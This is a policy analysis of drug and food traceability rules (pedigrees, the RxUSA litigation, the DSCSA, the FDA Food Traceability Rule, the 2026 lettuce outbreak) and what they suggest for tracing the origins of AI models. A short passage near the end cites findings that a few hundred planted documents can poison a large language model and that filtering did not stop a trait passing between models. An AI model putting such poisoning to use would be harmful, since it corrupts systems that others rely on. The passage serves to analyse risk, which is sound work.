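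The Act made wholesalers give their customers a pedigree, a statement listing the drug's earlier sales. It exempted any "authorized distributor of record", a wholesaler with an ongoing relationship with the manufacturer. The exemption made sense if authorized distributors always bought straight from the manufacturer, because then there was no earlier sale to list.

In practice they also bought from other wholesalers. Suppose a drug passes from a manufacturer $M$ to an authorized distributor $A$, then to a secondary wholesaler $S_1$, a second authorized distributor $B$, another secondary wholesaler $S_2$ and finally a pharmacy $P$:

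$$M \to A \to S_1 \to B \to S_2 \to P.$$

$S_2$ has to give the pharmacy a pedigree, but $B$ doesn't have to give one to $S_2$. In 1988, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote that a pedigree could start with "the manufacturer or authorized distributor of record". The agency meant the distributor that first bought the drug, here $A$, but wholesalers took the phrase to mean the most recent authorized distributor, so $S_2$ started its pedigree with $B$. If $S_1$ had slipped in counterfeits, the record of where they came from was lost when $B$ bought them. In its 2001 report to Congress, *The Prescription Drug Marketing Act*, the FDA acknowledged that the exemption undermined the purpose of the pedigree.

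FDA's final regulation, published in December 1999, required pedigrees to start with the manufacturer and counted a wholesaler as authorized only if it had a written agreement with the manufacturer. Manufacturers declined to sign with most small wholesalers, which couldn't carry a full product range or keep up the required line of credit. These secondary wholesalers would therefore have had to list sales that only an authorized distributor earlier in the chain knew about, much as a fine-tuner might have to describe training data that its base-model developer keeps secret. Authorized distributors didn't give their customers this information because supplying pedigrees would have meant changing their warehouse procedures.

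The draft FDA published in 1994 already had the problem, but an agency official later said the comments on it had given her no hint of the trouble to come. FDA postponed the regulation five times while it waited for Congress to change the exemption or for the industry to adopt electronic pedigrees, and finally set a date of December 1, 2006.

### RxUSA v. HHS

Seven wholesalers led by RxUSA sued FDA and its parent department that September. Several of them already subscribed to electronic pedigree systems, but few manufacturers or authorized distributors would use them. FDA had also confirmed in November that authorized distributors did not have to provide a pedigree to anyone, even for drugs they had bought from unauthorized distributors.

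In December 2006 Judge Joanna Seybert stopped FDA from enforcing the regulation while the case continued. In her opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, *RxUSA Wholesale, Inc. v. Department of Health & Human Services* (2006), she accepted that Congress had good reason to require pedigrees. But she objected that the regulation, combined with the exemption, "would essentially wipe out all the unauthorized distributors". The remaining companies would all be exempt, so no drug would come with a pedigree. In July 2008 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the injunction in *Department of Health & Human Services v. Rxusa Wholesale, Inc* (2008). It agreed that smaller distributors would have had to supply information that only authorized distributors held.

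Both courts held only that the wholesalers were more likely than not to win. The district court shelved the case in January 2009 without a final ruling on whether the regulation was lawful, and the injunction stayed in force. According to FDA's *BACKGROUNDER re: RxUSA Wholesale, Inc. v. HHS* (2010), the agency chose to follow the injunction nationwide to avoid favoring wholesalers in one district. It accepted pedigrees that went back only to the last authorized distributor, which had been the industry's practice since 1988.

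The plaintiffs' trade group, the National Coalition of Pharmaceutical Distributors, did not oppose tracing. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Injunction latest snag in FDA pedigree fiasco* (2007), its vice president, Gene Alley, described the ideal outcome as a universal pedigree that began with the manufacturer and covered authorized distributors too.

Both the judge and FDA repeated a warning that the regulation might put more than 4,000 small wholesalers out of business, out of roughly 6,500 in the country. The number came from industry representatives who met FDA in March 2000, and the Small Business Administration used it in a petition. The companies behind the forecast wanted the regulation withdrawn, and because of the injunction nobody learned whether they were right. The mechanism behind the forecast is more convincing than the number, since two courts examined it and FDA didn't dispute that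 the plaintiffs would be harmed.

### Florida's falling permit count

Florida went further than the federal government and provides the only before-and-after count of wholesalers. *Counterfeit and Diverted Drugs Threaten Public Health and Waste State Dollars* (2003), from the state legislature's research office, OPPAGA, reported that regulators suspected 50 to 55 of the state's 1,458 wholesalers of dealing in counterfeit or illegally obtained drugs.

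In one case, criminals relabeled about 110,000 bottles of a weak anemia drug as Procrit 20 times as strong, for an estimated profit of $46 million. They used forged pedigrees to move the bottles through four states and four wholesalers. Investigators found 800 boxes in the warehouse of a large Texas wholesaler that didn't know they were fake, and they recovered less than a tenth of the total.

The state changed its law that year so that, from July 2003, a wholesaler counted as an authorized distributor only if it bought directly from the manufacturer. Authorized distributors had to supply pedigrees only for a list of high-risk drugs, 34 of them by October 2005, while all other wholesalers had to supply them for everything they sold. The authorized distributors' exemption for unlisted drugs was due to end in July 2006. Buyers also had to verify the pedigrees they received.

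OPPAGA's *Legislature Strengthens Pedigree Paper, Wholesaler Permit Requirements* (2005) reported that the number of permitted wholesalers fell from 1,409 in June 2003 to 972 in October 2005, or 31 percent. In-state permits fell by 52 percent and out-of-state permits by 22 percent. If $x$ is the number of in-state wholesalers at the start, these figures give

$$0.48x + 0.78(1409 - x) = 972,$$

so $x$ is about 420. Each group therefore lost roughly 220 permits.

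Besides changing its pedigree rules, the state made wholesale permits harder to get. Applicants had to submit fingerprints for criminal checks, and the state could refuse anyone with a criminal record or without the money and experience to run a wholesale business. Inspectors visited in-state companies before granting or renewing a permit, and a permit from another state was no longer sufficient. Earlier inspections had found permitted warehouses with no drugs in them, and regulators suspected they were cover for illegal deals. Some of the lost permits probably belonged to companies like these. The state partly wanted the number of wholesalers to fall.

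The statistics are also ambiguous. The 2003 law turned 551 out-of-state wholesale permits into permits for "non-resident manufacturers", and OPPAGA notes that "the total" includes them but doesn't specify which total. If both the earlier and later totals include them, the number of actual wholesalers fell from 858 to 421, and the number of out-of-state wholesalers fell by about 50 percent, almost the same as in-state ones. On that reading, the gap between 52 and 22 percent came from counting manufacturers that the new rules hardly affected, and it doesn't show that local firms suffered more.

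Alley later gave a more dramatic account in Lamb's *Unintended Outcomes May Prompt PDMA Rule Changes*, based on interviews in April 2007. He said that Florida had gone from more than 1,500 wholesalers the year before to a "few hundred". His starting figure can't be right for 2006, since the state had counted 972 the previous October. The few hundred might be right if he left out the reclassified manufacturers. He also said that his own company had turned away Florida customers because its suppliers wouldn't provide the history, and that the large wholesalers willing to provide it usually charged high fees. This is direct testimony that a small wholesaler lost sales because of pedigrees, though Alley was campaigning against the exemption.

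Another change in the market could have had the same effect. Lamb notes that the major distributors had by then reduced or stopped buying from secondary wholesalers, so the wholesalers lost some of their biggest customers. The coming pedigree rules may have been part of the reason, but the distributors had also seen the counterfeiting cases. Florida's figures don't show how much of the effect came from the rules and how much from the lost customers, and OPPAGA didn't compare Florida with a state that hadn't changed its rules.

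### What inspectors found in the pedigrees

Florida's inspectors discovered that pedigrees could be false and that buyers sometimes didn't check. OPPAGA traced one such shipment:

1. A manufacturer sold a drug to an authorized wholesaler in Florida.
2. The wholesaler sold it to a closed pharmacy, one that serves the patients of hospitals or nursing homes and may not resell its stock to wholesalers.
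3. The pharmacy illegally transferred the drug to a warehouse in the Northeast, with false documents.
4. The warehouse shipped it, again with false documents, to another wholesaler in the region.
5. A different Florida wholesaler bought it and made no attempt to verify the pedigree.

The drug was genuine, but no one could confirm how the companies had stored it. In another case, investigators had found drugs in a car trunk in August that should have been refrigerated. OPPAGA concluded that the last buyer would have discovered the fraud if it had verified the sales history, as the new law required. A paper pedigree travels with the drug, so whoever holds the drug can rewrite the pedigree. To verify it, a buyer has to contact the earlier sellers one by one, and a wholesaler buying at a discount has little reason to do that unless an inspector might ask.

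### The Drug Supply Chain Security Act

Congress replaced the pedigree rule in November 2013 with the Drug Supply Chain Security Act. The Act covers manufacturers, repackagers, wholesalers and dispensers (mostly pharmacies), and it ended the exemption for authorized distributors. Manufacturers mark each package with a product identifier, which consists of the drug's code, a serial number, the lot number and the expiration date. Companies may trade only with licensed or registered partners and must investigate suspicious products.

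At first each seller also had to pass on a history of every earlier sale back to the manufacturer, which was the old pedigree with fewer exceptions. The Act ended that requirement in November 2023, when its electronic system was due to start. A seller now sends the buyer a record of that sale, including the packages' serial numbers, and a statement that the seller has complied with the law. If there is a recall or a suspicious package, companies must help the authorities piece together the drug's full path from these separate records.

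This design avoids the problem in RxUSA, because no wholesaler has to obtain its supplier's records before it can sell. It is also less fragile than a pedigree, in which one exempt company was enough to erase the record of all earlier sales. Both parties to a sale keep a record of it, and each package has its own number, so an investigator can work backward from the pharmacy and forward from the manufacturer. If one wholesaler in the middle has lost its files, the companies on either side can still show that it bought and sold the package. The drawback is that the pharmacist no longer sees the package's path and has to trust that someone could reconstruct it.

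FDA gave the industry extra time and set the deadlines by position in the chain. Hogan Lovells' *DSCSA supply chain rules in 2026, and how upstream partners can de-risk* gives the first three, and FDA the last:

| Companies | Deadline for electronic package-level tracing |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | May 2025 |
| Wholesalers | August 2025 |
| Larger pharmacies | November 2025 |
| Small pharmacies | November 27, 2027 |

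ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief* reports that on August 6 FDA extended the small-pharmacy exemption by a year beyond November 27, 2026, the end date that some guidance from earlier in the year still gives. According to FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*, a pharmacy qualifies if the company that owns it has no more than 25 full-time pharmacists and qualified technicians. It doesn't have to apply for the exemption. Its suppliers are also exempt in their dealings with it, so a wholesaler may have to run old and new methods side by side.

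The exemption covers only some of the electronic requirements. Small pharmacies must still buy from authorized partners and keep transaction records. In April 2026 FDA sent a warning letter to Pure Indulgence Aesthetics, which couldn't show that it had done so and had handled products without an identifier.

Larger pharmacies have had trouble even though their suppliers had earlier deadlines. Hogan Lovells reports that pharmacies at an FDA meeting in September 2025 complained of incomplete or inaccurate data from suppliers and slow responses to correction requests. Many of their contracts didn't name a person to contact. The complaints came a month after the wholesalers' deadline, so they may reflect early difficulties more than lasting ones.

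### Europe's central check

The EU's Falsified Medicines Directive of 2011 requires much less of wholesalers. *Falsified Medicines Directive in a Secondary Care Environment* (Merks, Religioni and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which had to be running by February 9, 2019. The manufacturer seals each package against tampering, prints a unique code on it, and uploads the code to a European hub, which passes it to a national database. When a pharmacist scans the package, the database confirms that the code exists and then cancels it, so a second package with the same code will fail the check.

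Under European law, wholesalers don't pass on any sales history. They have to check packages that customers return and packages bought from a wholesaler that doesn't hold the product's marketing authorization, but they don't have to scan goods that come straight from the manufacturer. A small wholesaler can verify a doubtful package by querying the database, without help from the company that sold it. RxUSA wouldn't have needed sales histories from its suppliers if European law had governed its business.

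The European system was designed to catch fakes and reveals less about how they entered the supply chain. A fake with a code copied from a real package can also pass if a pharmacist scans it before the real one. But *The impact of global falsified medicines regulation on healthcare stakeholders* (Melia, English and Naughton, 2024) reports that scans in Germany in 2023 exposed fake packages of the diabetes drug Ozempic because their serial numbers were inactive. Investigators then traced the packages to wholesalers in Austria and Germany.

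### Costs for small and large companies

Small wholesalers have little money to absorb a new fixed cost. *1.3 Major Categories of Wholesalers*, part of an industry profile that consultants prepared for the FDA, puts average after-tax profit in 1998 at 0.62 percent of sales. At that margin, a wholesaler with $10 million in sales would earn $62,000 a year, and McKesson, then the largest with $21.5 billion in sales, would earn about $133 million. A hypothetical $50,000 software project would take about 80 percent of the small company's profit and less than 0.05 percent of McKesson's. These profits are illustrative, since secondary wholesalers may have had different margins.

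Figures for actual spending by company size are hard to find. In *Secondary Wholesaler Challenges During Implementation of DSCSA Required Track and Trace Platforms* (2020), one small secondary wholesaler described to FDA its attempts to install a system for verifying returned drugs, an early requirement of the Act, but gave no dollar amounts. The first attempt cost more than double the company's previous technology budget and took hundreds of hours of work. The company canceled it after 12 months because the new software wouldn't connect with the system that ran its business. It then bought a cheaper product through its existing software supplier, apparently for less than a fifth of its annual technology budget plus a small setup fee, but that product didn't cover the package-level tracing due in 2023.

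The large gap between the two attempts suggests that a small company's costs depend heavily on whether its software supplier has already solved the problem. The wholesaler also spent two years of several employees' time on an accreditation that was officially voluntary but that its customers and suppliers expected.

Merks and colleagues studied a larger operation, a hospital pharmacy in the Austrian Tyrol that supplies 16 hospitals with 2.25 million packages a year. Scanning by hand would have required 3.5 more full-time employees. At about 1,700 working hours a year each, that is nine or ten seconds per package. A smaller pharmacy would pay roughly the same labor cost per package but would have to spread the cost of a scanning machine over fewer packages.

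Official estimates don't fill the gap. FDA proposed national licensing standards for wholesalers in 2022, with an analysis of costs and benefits, but licensing is a different expense from tracing. Desjardins (2022), in *FDA Struggles to Pinpoint Impacts of Proposed Rule*, also called the information behind the proposal vague and incomplete.

The Act requires an independent consultant to study whether small pharmacies can get the necessary equipment, whether it is prohibitively expensive, and whether it works with their existing systems. NCPA's *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026), a notice from the independent pharmacists' association, reports that more than 500 pharmacies and other small dispensers responded to the study's survey. FDA must publish the final assessment for comment and hold a public meeting. Until then, the extended exemption is evidence that the agency isn't confident small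 pharmacies can comply, but it doesn't measure what compliance would cost them.

### Did tracing concentrate the market?

*When Security Creates Scarcity* (2025), by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, argues that high compliance costs drive consolidation and that the largest companies gain most from enforcement. It adds that pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that handle drug insurance claims, now audit pharmacies' tracing records and may take back payments when documents are missing. Independent pharmacies are more likely to have gaps in their records because they often lack compliance staff. This mechanism is plausible and fits the small wholesaler's report to FDA, but the article gives no figures for market shares, closures or costs before and after the Act.

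Most of the concentration in drug wholesaling also predates the tracing rules. FDA's 2001 report found that five companies already made 90 percent of sales, while 83 percent of the more than 6,500 wholesalers had fewer than 20 employees. The five became three in 2001, when AmeriSource merged with Bergen Brunswig and Cardinal bought Bindley Western. Florida's law came two years later, and a court blocked the strict federal regulation before it could have much effect. Companies may have anticipated the regulation, but the mergers followed earlier attempts among the same companies, which the government had stopped in court in 1998.

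Hundreds of small wholesalers could also close with little change in the leaders' market share, because all the wholesalers outside the top five together held about a tenth of the market. The closures would matter more to the independent pharmacies and doctors' offices that small wholesalers served, which bought too little to interest the large ones. The industry warned FDA in 2000 that some of these buyers might be left without a supplier. Alvarez & Marsal similarly says hospitals have lost alternative sources during shortages, but again gives no data.

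Research on the European rules is also inconclusive. Melia and colleagues searched three databases and found only 13 studies of how rules against falsified medicines had affected legitimate companies and patients. Eleven covered Europe. Most examined hospital pharmacies or patients, and few examined manufacturers or wholesalers. The review concluded that the rules had not yet clearly achieved their main aim of strengthening the supply chain.

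The legal record in RxUSA is therefore still the strongest evidence that tracing can remove companies from the middle of the supply chain. In that case, the duty to trace fell on companies whose suppliers could refuse to help. Florida's count is consistent with this explanation, but the state was also expelling suspect companies at the time. The only evidence on the 2013 Act, which gives every company the same basic duties, is testimony from affected businesses. FDA's assessment should provide better figures for small pharmacies, but it doesn't cover wholesalers.

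## What did tracing rules do to the food supply chain?

Tracing rules have made food companies keep more records, but there is little evidence so far that the rules changed which companies survive. Since 2005 the European Union has required every food business to know its immediate suppliers and business customers. The United States adopted a stricter system of lot codes for high-risk foods in 2022, but Congress has barred the government from enforcing it before July 2028. Large supermarkets have set their own tracing requirements, often for every food they sell.

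Food is in one respect a better comparison for AI than drugs are, because companies cut, mix and repack food along the supply chain, much as developers fine-tune and merge models. A drug package usually reaches the pharmacy unchanged.

### One step back, one step forward

Article 18 of the EU's General Food Law requires a food company to know which businesses supplied it and which businesses it supplied, and to tell the authorities on demand. Guidance from the European Commission (2016) extends the duty to transporters, cold stores and brokers who never handle the goods. Shops don't have to record their shoppers, according to the European Commission's *Safety requirements*.

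The law doesn't require a company to link what comes in with what goes out. Suppose a salad maker buys lettuce from three growers on Monday and ships bags to 40 shops on Tuesday. It complies if it can list the three growers and the 40 shops, even if it has no idea whose lettuce went where. An investigator with one bad bag then has three growers to check, and more if the growers' own suppliers matter. If the company at step $i$ could have used any of $b_i$ suppliers, the number of possible sources after $k$ steps is

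$$b_1 \times b_2 \times \cdots \times b_k,$$

so three steps with three suppliers each leave 27 candidates.

The European Commission says that tracking batches inside the company would make withdrawals more precise, but it lets each business decide whether to do so according to its size, and expects this flexibility to keep costs down. Recording a batch number is "not compulsory", though the Commission calls it very helpful. The duty to trace food also stops at the EU's border. An importer must know which foreign company exported the food, but that company doesn't have to know anything further. Some European buyers ask foreign suppliers for more, and the Commission treats those requests as a matter of contract.

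A rule like this would have revealed little about Composer 2. Cursor would have named Fireworks as its supplier and Fireworks would have named Moonshot, but Cursor would not have had to record which of its products contained Kimi K2.5. The records would also have stopped at Moonshot, a company outside the EU, and would not have covered the training data.

### One lot of lettuce under the US rule

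The US Food Traceability Rule covers foods that FDA has listed as needing closer tracking, including fresh lettuce. FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the rule also covers bagged salad mix containing fresh lettuce. Companies must record specific data at specific events as food moves through the supply chain. The most important item is the traceability lot code, which identifies one lot of food and stays with it until a company transforms the food into something else.

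The table follows an invented lot of iceberg lettuce, using the requirements in FDA's *Food Traceability Rule*.

| Event | Company | Main items recorded | Lot code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Farm | Field, date, quantity, who receives the lettuce | None yet |
| Cooling | Cooling company | Farm, place and date of cooling | None yet |
| First packing | Packer | Farm, field, dates of harvest and cooling, quantity packed | Assigns A |
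| Shipping and receiving | Packer, then processor | Code, quantity, dates, where the lettuce came from and went, who assigned the code | A |
| Transformation | Processor | 400 cartons of lot A and 100 of lot B used; amount of shredded lettuce made | Assigns C |
| Shipping and receiving | Processor, distribution center, shop | The same items as in the earlier shipment | C |

If shoppers fall ill, FDA can start with the shop's record of code C. That record gives the location of the processor that assigned the code, or a reference leading to it, so investigators can go straight there. The processor's files show that it made lot C from lots A and B, and the packers' files give the farms and fields. Investigators need records from the shop, the processor and the two packers, however many warehouses handled the lettuce in between. They can then work forward from the suspect field to find other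 shops that received its lettuce.

FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* requires companies to produce their records within 24 hours of a request, or within a reasonable time that FDA agrees to. In an outbreak, they must also give FDA a sortable spreadsheet. Each company needs a written traceability plan, and a farm's plan must include a map of its fields.

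The shop in this example never learns which farms grew the lettuce, because the processor and the packers keep that information in their own files. This protects suppliers who don't want customers to know their sources. For the same reason, lot codes for AI models would help a regulator more than a buyer. A code on Composer 2 would lead to Cursor, whose transformation record would list the Kimi lot it used, but a customer without access to that record would see only Cursor's name.

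The US food tracing rule requires a new record after much smaller changes than those that make a company a new provider under the EU's AI Act. Under the Act's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally counts as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute to do so. The food rule requires a new record for any transformation of a listed food, which includes mixing, repacking or just relabeling it. Under a similar rule for AI, a company that put its own brand on someone else's unchanged model would have to record which model it started with.

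A company that owns several stages of the supply chain still has to keep records for each one. In one of FDA's worked examples, a farm that grows, cools, packs and ships its own cucumbers has to keep records for all four steps. Moving food between two addresses of the same company also counts as a shipment. The farm's advantage is that it never has to wait for another company to send the data.

### Where companies lose the code

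Food often loses its lot code in the warehouse. *Identifying Additional Flexibilities for Satisfying the Food Traceability Rule's Lot-Level Tracking Requirement*, an FDA discussion paper, describes the problems companies reported to the agency. Pallets can arrive with several lots on them. Workers mix old and new lots when they refill the slots they pick orders from. They also open cases to send a shop a few items, and the code was often only on the case. Some distribution centers say that accurate tracking would require scanning every case, and that the cost might be prohibitive.

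In the paper, FDA asked about two ways to loosen the requirement. A distribution center could report a range of lots that a shipment might contain, or infer the lots from the order in which workers normally pick them. In FDA's example of the second method, the center believes it sent lots 5, 6 and 7 and adds that lots 4 and 8 are possible.

That uncertainty widens the recall. Suppose every shipment holds three consecutive lots and the center always lists one extra on each side. If lot 6 is contaminated, it is in the shipments that begin with lot 4, 5 or 6, but the records also list it for those that begin with lot 3 or 7. If shipments are spread evenly across starting lots, the recall covers two thirds more of them than necessary. A center that reported only its best guess would avoid the extra recalls, but a wrong guess could leave contaminated lettuce in a shop that nobody warned.

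The industry disagrees about who should do the work. *FDA's Food Traceability Public Meeting* (Wolff, Warf and Taggart, 2026) describes a June meeting at which retail groups wanted more from manufacturers, where the lot codes originate, while a manufacturers' association wanted more flexibility for manufacturers. Other speakers argued that inferred codes would slow investigations and that FDA should allow them only as a transitional measure. Each group preferred that someone else in the chain bear the burden, as the integrators and model developers did when they commented on GSA's clause.

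### The lettuce outbreak of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the parasite Cyclospora sickened thousands of Americans, many of whom had eaten at Taco Bell. According to FDA's *Investigation of Multistate Outbreak of Cyclospora Illnesses* (2026), the agency announced on July 16 that its tracing pointed to a single supplier of iceberg lettuce from Mexico. The next day it named Taylor Farms de Mexico, which began a recall. Health officials eventually confirmed 12,883 illnesses in 21 states, including 570 hospitalizations and two deaths.

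FDA's investigators looked for a supplier shared by several restaurants where sick people had eaten. This method can work even with poor records. If an innocent supplier serves a share $p$ of all restaurants, and restaurants choose suppliers independently, the chance that it serves all $m$ of the affected ones is $p^m$. A supplier with 30 percent of the market would serve all five affected restaurants by chance about once in 400 times. Restaurants in one chain don't choose independently, though, so a supplier common to many Taco Bell locations is weaker evidence than the formula suggests. FDA also relied on interviews. In a Michigan analysis of 190 Taco Bell customers, 90 percent of the patients had eaten iceberg lettuce.

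Laboratory tests helped the investigators less. FDA announced a positive lettuce sample on July 18 but withdrew the result the next day as a false positive, which left it with no confirmed positive sample. The recall was based on records and interviews. Auditors of AI models are often in a similar position, since they can seldom identify a particular source of training data by testing the finished model.

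Bill Marler, a lawyer whose firm represents many of the victims, argues that lot codes would have made the search faster. He wrote in *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11* (Marler, 2026) that the tracing took weeks, largely because records between the packer and the restaurants probably lacked a matching code. This is his inference, and he has an interest in the case. FDA's public account doesn't describe what delayed the search. Marler also puts the number of victims above 20,000, whereas FDA counts only laboratory-confirmed cases and expects the true number to be higher than its count.

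A precise trace did not keep the Taylor Farms recall narrow. CIDRAP's *After withdrawing false-positive test, FDA says Taylor Farms lettuce still a focus* (2026) reports that, according to Taylor Farms, FDA's tracing indicated one independent farm with less than 1 percent of the US iceberg supply. The company still withdrew all its iceberg lettuce grown in central Mexico indefinitely. Growers there who supplied Taylor Farms for the American market lost that outlet even if nobody suspected their fields. Better records might have spared some of them, but a company facing thousands of sick customers may not want to rely on records.

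### A rule that nobody has had to follow

Congress ordered the US tracing rule in a 2011 food safety law, and FDA issued it in November 2022 with a compliance date of January 20, 2026. Companies told FDA that they needed more time, and even the few that were nearly ready worried about depending on data from suppliers that weren't. For that reason, FDA wanted everyone to start on the same day. The drug tracing law instead set deadlines in stages, from manufacturers to pharmacies.

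FDA then proposed a 30-month delay, to July 20, 2028, and Congress barred it from enforcing the rule before then. Congress also told FDA to look for more flexibility in the lot-code requirement. Marler considers that instruction a greater threat than the delay, because he believes the lot code is the only part of the rule that speeds up an investigation. He wants Congress to drop the provision when it replaces the current stopgap funding law, which expires on December 11, 2026. During the lettuce outbreak, the Safe Food Coalition asked Congress to end the delay (Beach, 2026, *Coalition wants Congress to rescind delay of food traceability rule*).

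The rule has always exempted the smallest businesses. eCFR's *Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* (2022) leaves out produce farms with sales of up to $25,000 a year and restaurants and food shops with sales of up to $250,000, both adjusted for inflation. Beach (2026) reports in *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule* that FDA now plans guidance that would also exempt certain restaurants and other small food businesses with revenue between $250,000 and $1 million. The exemptions reduce costs for the businesses least able to afford them, but they also mean that tracing stops at places where many people eat.

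### Supermarkets set their own terms

On December 1, 2023, more than two years before the original federal deadline, the supermarket chain Kroger wrote to its suppliers that it intended to collect tracing data for all food entering its facilities by June 30, 2025, including foods that aren't on FDA's list (Waldrop, 2024, *Accelerated deadline*). Randy Fields, head of ReposiTrak, which sells tracing software, estimated that the federal rule covered 5,000 to 7,000 of the 60,000 products in a typical large store. By that estimate, Kroger's policy covered roughly ten times as many products as the law.

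Other chains followed with tracing requirements of their own. Food Dive reports that ReposiTrak counted more than 70 retailers, wholesalers and food-service companies that have them. Nearly half of these companies, including Walmart, Target and Albertsons, ask every food supplier for data. Aldi, Publix, Wegmans and others have set earlier deadlines than FDA's. ReposiTrak profits when suppliers feel urgency, and its figures count announced policies, so they don't show how many shipments any chain has refused for lack of a code. Some suppliers hadn't started work on tracing, either because of the federal delay or because their foods weren't on FDA's list.

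Retailers have asked for looser federal rules on their own warehouses while requiring complete data from suppliers. These positions are consistent because a chain saves money if the codes it receives are usable and someone else has paid for them. On ReposiTrak's network, suppliers pay a flat fee and retailers pay nothing. The fee takes a larger share of sales from small suppliers than from large ones. Some speakers at FDA's June meeting complained that customers require different proprietary platforms, so a supplier with several customers may have to pay for and learn several systems.

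Buyers can also demand records from suppliers that the law exempts. FDA doesn't require lot codes from a farm that sells $20,000 of produce a year, but a supermarket can refuse to buy from the farm without them. Fields predicted that "no one's going to get exemptions" in practice, because a buyer can't easily verify that a supplier qualifies. He sells software, so he has a commercial interest in the prediction. Buyers of AI can also demand records that the law doesn't require. The AI Act exempts most open-source developers from documenting their models for downstream companies, but a bank can demand those documents before it uses a product built on an open-source model.

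### Tracing, hygiene and scandal

FDA hasn't enforced the US rule, so there can't be a before-and-after count of companies like Florida's count of drug wholesalers. The supermarkets' demands have been in force for longer, but the published figures give the number of buyers that made them, not the number of suppliers that lost business. The concerns small companies raised at FDA's meetings are forecasts by people who would pay the costs.

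There is a plausible economic reason to expect some change. Suppose 20 farms supply one processor, an outbreak costs $10 million, and nobody can tell which farm caused it, so the farms share the loss equally. A farm that cuts its yearly chance of causing an outbreak by 0.1 percentage points saves itself only

$$0.001 \times \frac{\$10{,}000{,}000}{20} = \$500$$

a year on average. If tracing identifies the farm and it has to pay the whole loss, the same precaution saves it $10,000. Better tracing therefore makes a $5,000 precaution worth buying. It also makes the business more dangerous for a farm that can't afford the precaution or the insurance, and a processor might prefer fewer, larger suppliers that can pay if something goes wrong. The example assumes that victims can collect from the farm. A small farm would go bankrupt long before it had paid $10 million, which weakens the incentive.

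The effects of tracing rules are hard to separate from those of other safety rules and of outbreaks. The EU's food law applied alongside duties to control hazards in production, so a company that closed after 2005 might have had no trouble with its records but been unable to afford new equipment or procedures. Taco Bell stopped using lettuce from Taylor Farms de Mexico because people were ill, and it would probably have done so whatever the tracing rules were.

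The American list of high-risk foods could in principle help to isolate the effect of tracing, because it includes cucumbers but not onions. If small cucumber growers started closing faster than small onion growers after the rule takes effect in July 2028, that would be evidence that lot codes contributed, since the two groups share other pressures. But onion growers who sell to Kroger already have to supply tracing data, so the supermarkets' broad demands have partly weakened the comparison.

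### How far models resemble food

Pooled training data seems similar to grain from many farms in one silo, or ground beef from many animals. After pooling, nobody can tell which farm a particular grain came from. The US rule does not cover meat regulated by the Department of Agriculture. It has lighter requirements for raw commodities, other than fresh produce, that companies combine from separately managed farms before processing. Under the text in the eCFR, registered businesses that handle these commodities need only name their immediate source and immediate customer. A lawmaker could similarly require only the name of the company that supplied a collection of web data.

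But a mixture of food is simpler than a trained model. If farm $i$ delivers a quantity $m_i$, the silo holds $\sum_i m_i$, and each farm's share remains physically present. Training works differently. In a simple form of it, each piece of data $x_t$ adjusts the parameters a little, in a direction $g$ that depends on what the model has already learned:

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} g(x_t, \theta_{t-1}),$$

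where $\theta_0$ is the starting model and $\eta$ the size of each step. Subtracting one document's term from the sum doesn't give the model that would have existed without the document, because the document also changed every later adjustment. The reliable way to remove it is to train again without it. Nothing in the finished weights corresponds to the bad farm's grain.

Dilution is also less reassuring for training data than for food. Mixing a little contaminated grain into a large silo lowers the amount of contaminant in each loaf, and for many contaminants that lowers the risk. In the poisoning experiment described earlier, about 250 planted documents had the same effect on a large model as on a small one, even though they were a far smaller fraction of the large model's data.

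Food companies can often make a doubtful ingredient safe. The US rule excuses food from further lot tracking after a "kill step", a process such as cooking that greatly reduces dangerous microbes, if the company keeps records of the food it received and of the kill step. AI developers have no equally reliable treatment. Filtering the training data did not stop one model's preference for owls from passing to another, and further training removes some inherited flaws but leaves others.

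Food inspectors can also compare quantities, because lot records include amounts. A packer that received 100 cartons from a farm and shipped 150 under the same lot code would have to explain the extra 50. This check doesn't work for models, because copying a model doesn't use up the original. One download can become a thousand copies, and no stock count would reveal them.

Food and AI models differ most in recalls. The lettuce recalled in July 2026 had best-by dates no later than August 3. A month after the recall, FDA had confirmed distribution in 31 states and thought the lettuce might have reached eight other places, but by then hardly anyone could still be eating it. Downloaded models don't spoil, so if Moonshot discovered a flaw in Kimi K2.5 and withdrew the file from its own pages, the copies on other companies' servers would keep working, and Moonshot would have no list of who held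 them.

A model that runs only on its provider's servers is easier to recall than lettuce, because the provider can replace it without knowing where its users are. Cursor, for example, could replace Composer 2 for all its users in an afternoon. Lot codes would add little for such models. They would be most useful for open-weight models, whose developers have the least control over who passes the file on and whether anyone keeps the code attached.

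## Do demands for tracing push out companies in the middle?

Very few AI intermediaries are publicly known to have lost business because they couldn't document a model's origins. But the records on the largest model hub are so thin that many intermediaries would be unable to comply if buyers insisted on complete ones. Fine-tuners look most exposed, since customers can ask them about base-model training data that only the original developer knows about. Hosts and cloud catalogs may gain, because they already hold many of the contracts and licenses customers want to see.

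The last column of this table is a prediction.

| Intermediary | What it usually knows | What a customer can ask it to prove | Likely effect of tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Who uploaded a file, when, and what they wrote about it | That a file matches the developer's upload | Strengthens it |
| Fine-tuner | Its own data and steps, and the parent it started from | The parent's name and license, and its own data | Threatens it if buyers also want the parent's data |
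| Host | Which weights it runs, and its contract with the developer | That it runs the named model with permission | Strengthens it, especially if it has signed with the developer |
| Router | Which model and host answered each request | A log of those answers | Could go either way |
| Cloud catalog | Who made, published and runs each model it lists | That the supplier accepted its terms | Strengthens it |
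| Data supplier | Where it got the data, and on what terms | Its right to sell the data | Helps suppliers with licenses, hurts those without |

Intermediaries, both companies and volunteers, were growing quickly before most of the demands began. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face up to August 2025. Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models, for instance by compressing them to run on cheaper hardware, accounted for more than 22 percent of recent downloads. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. These figures can't show whether tracing slows the growth of intermediaries, because they end in the month when the EU's duties started to apply, and a download doesn't show that anyone built a product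 with the model.

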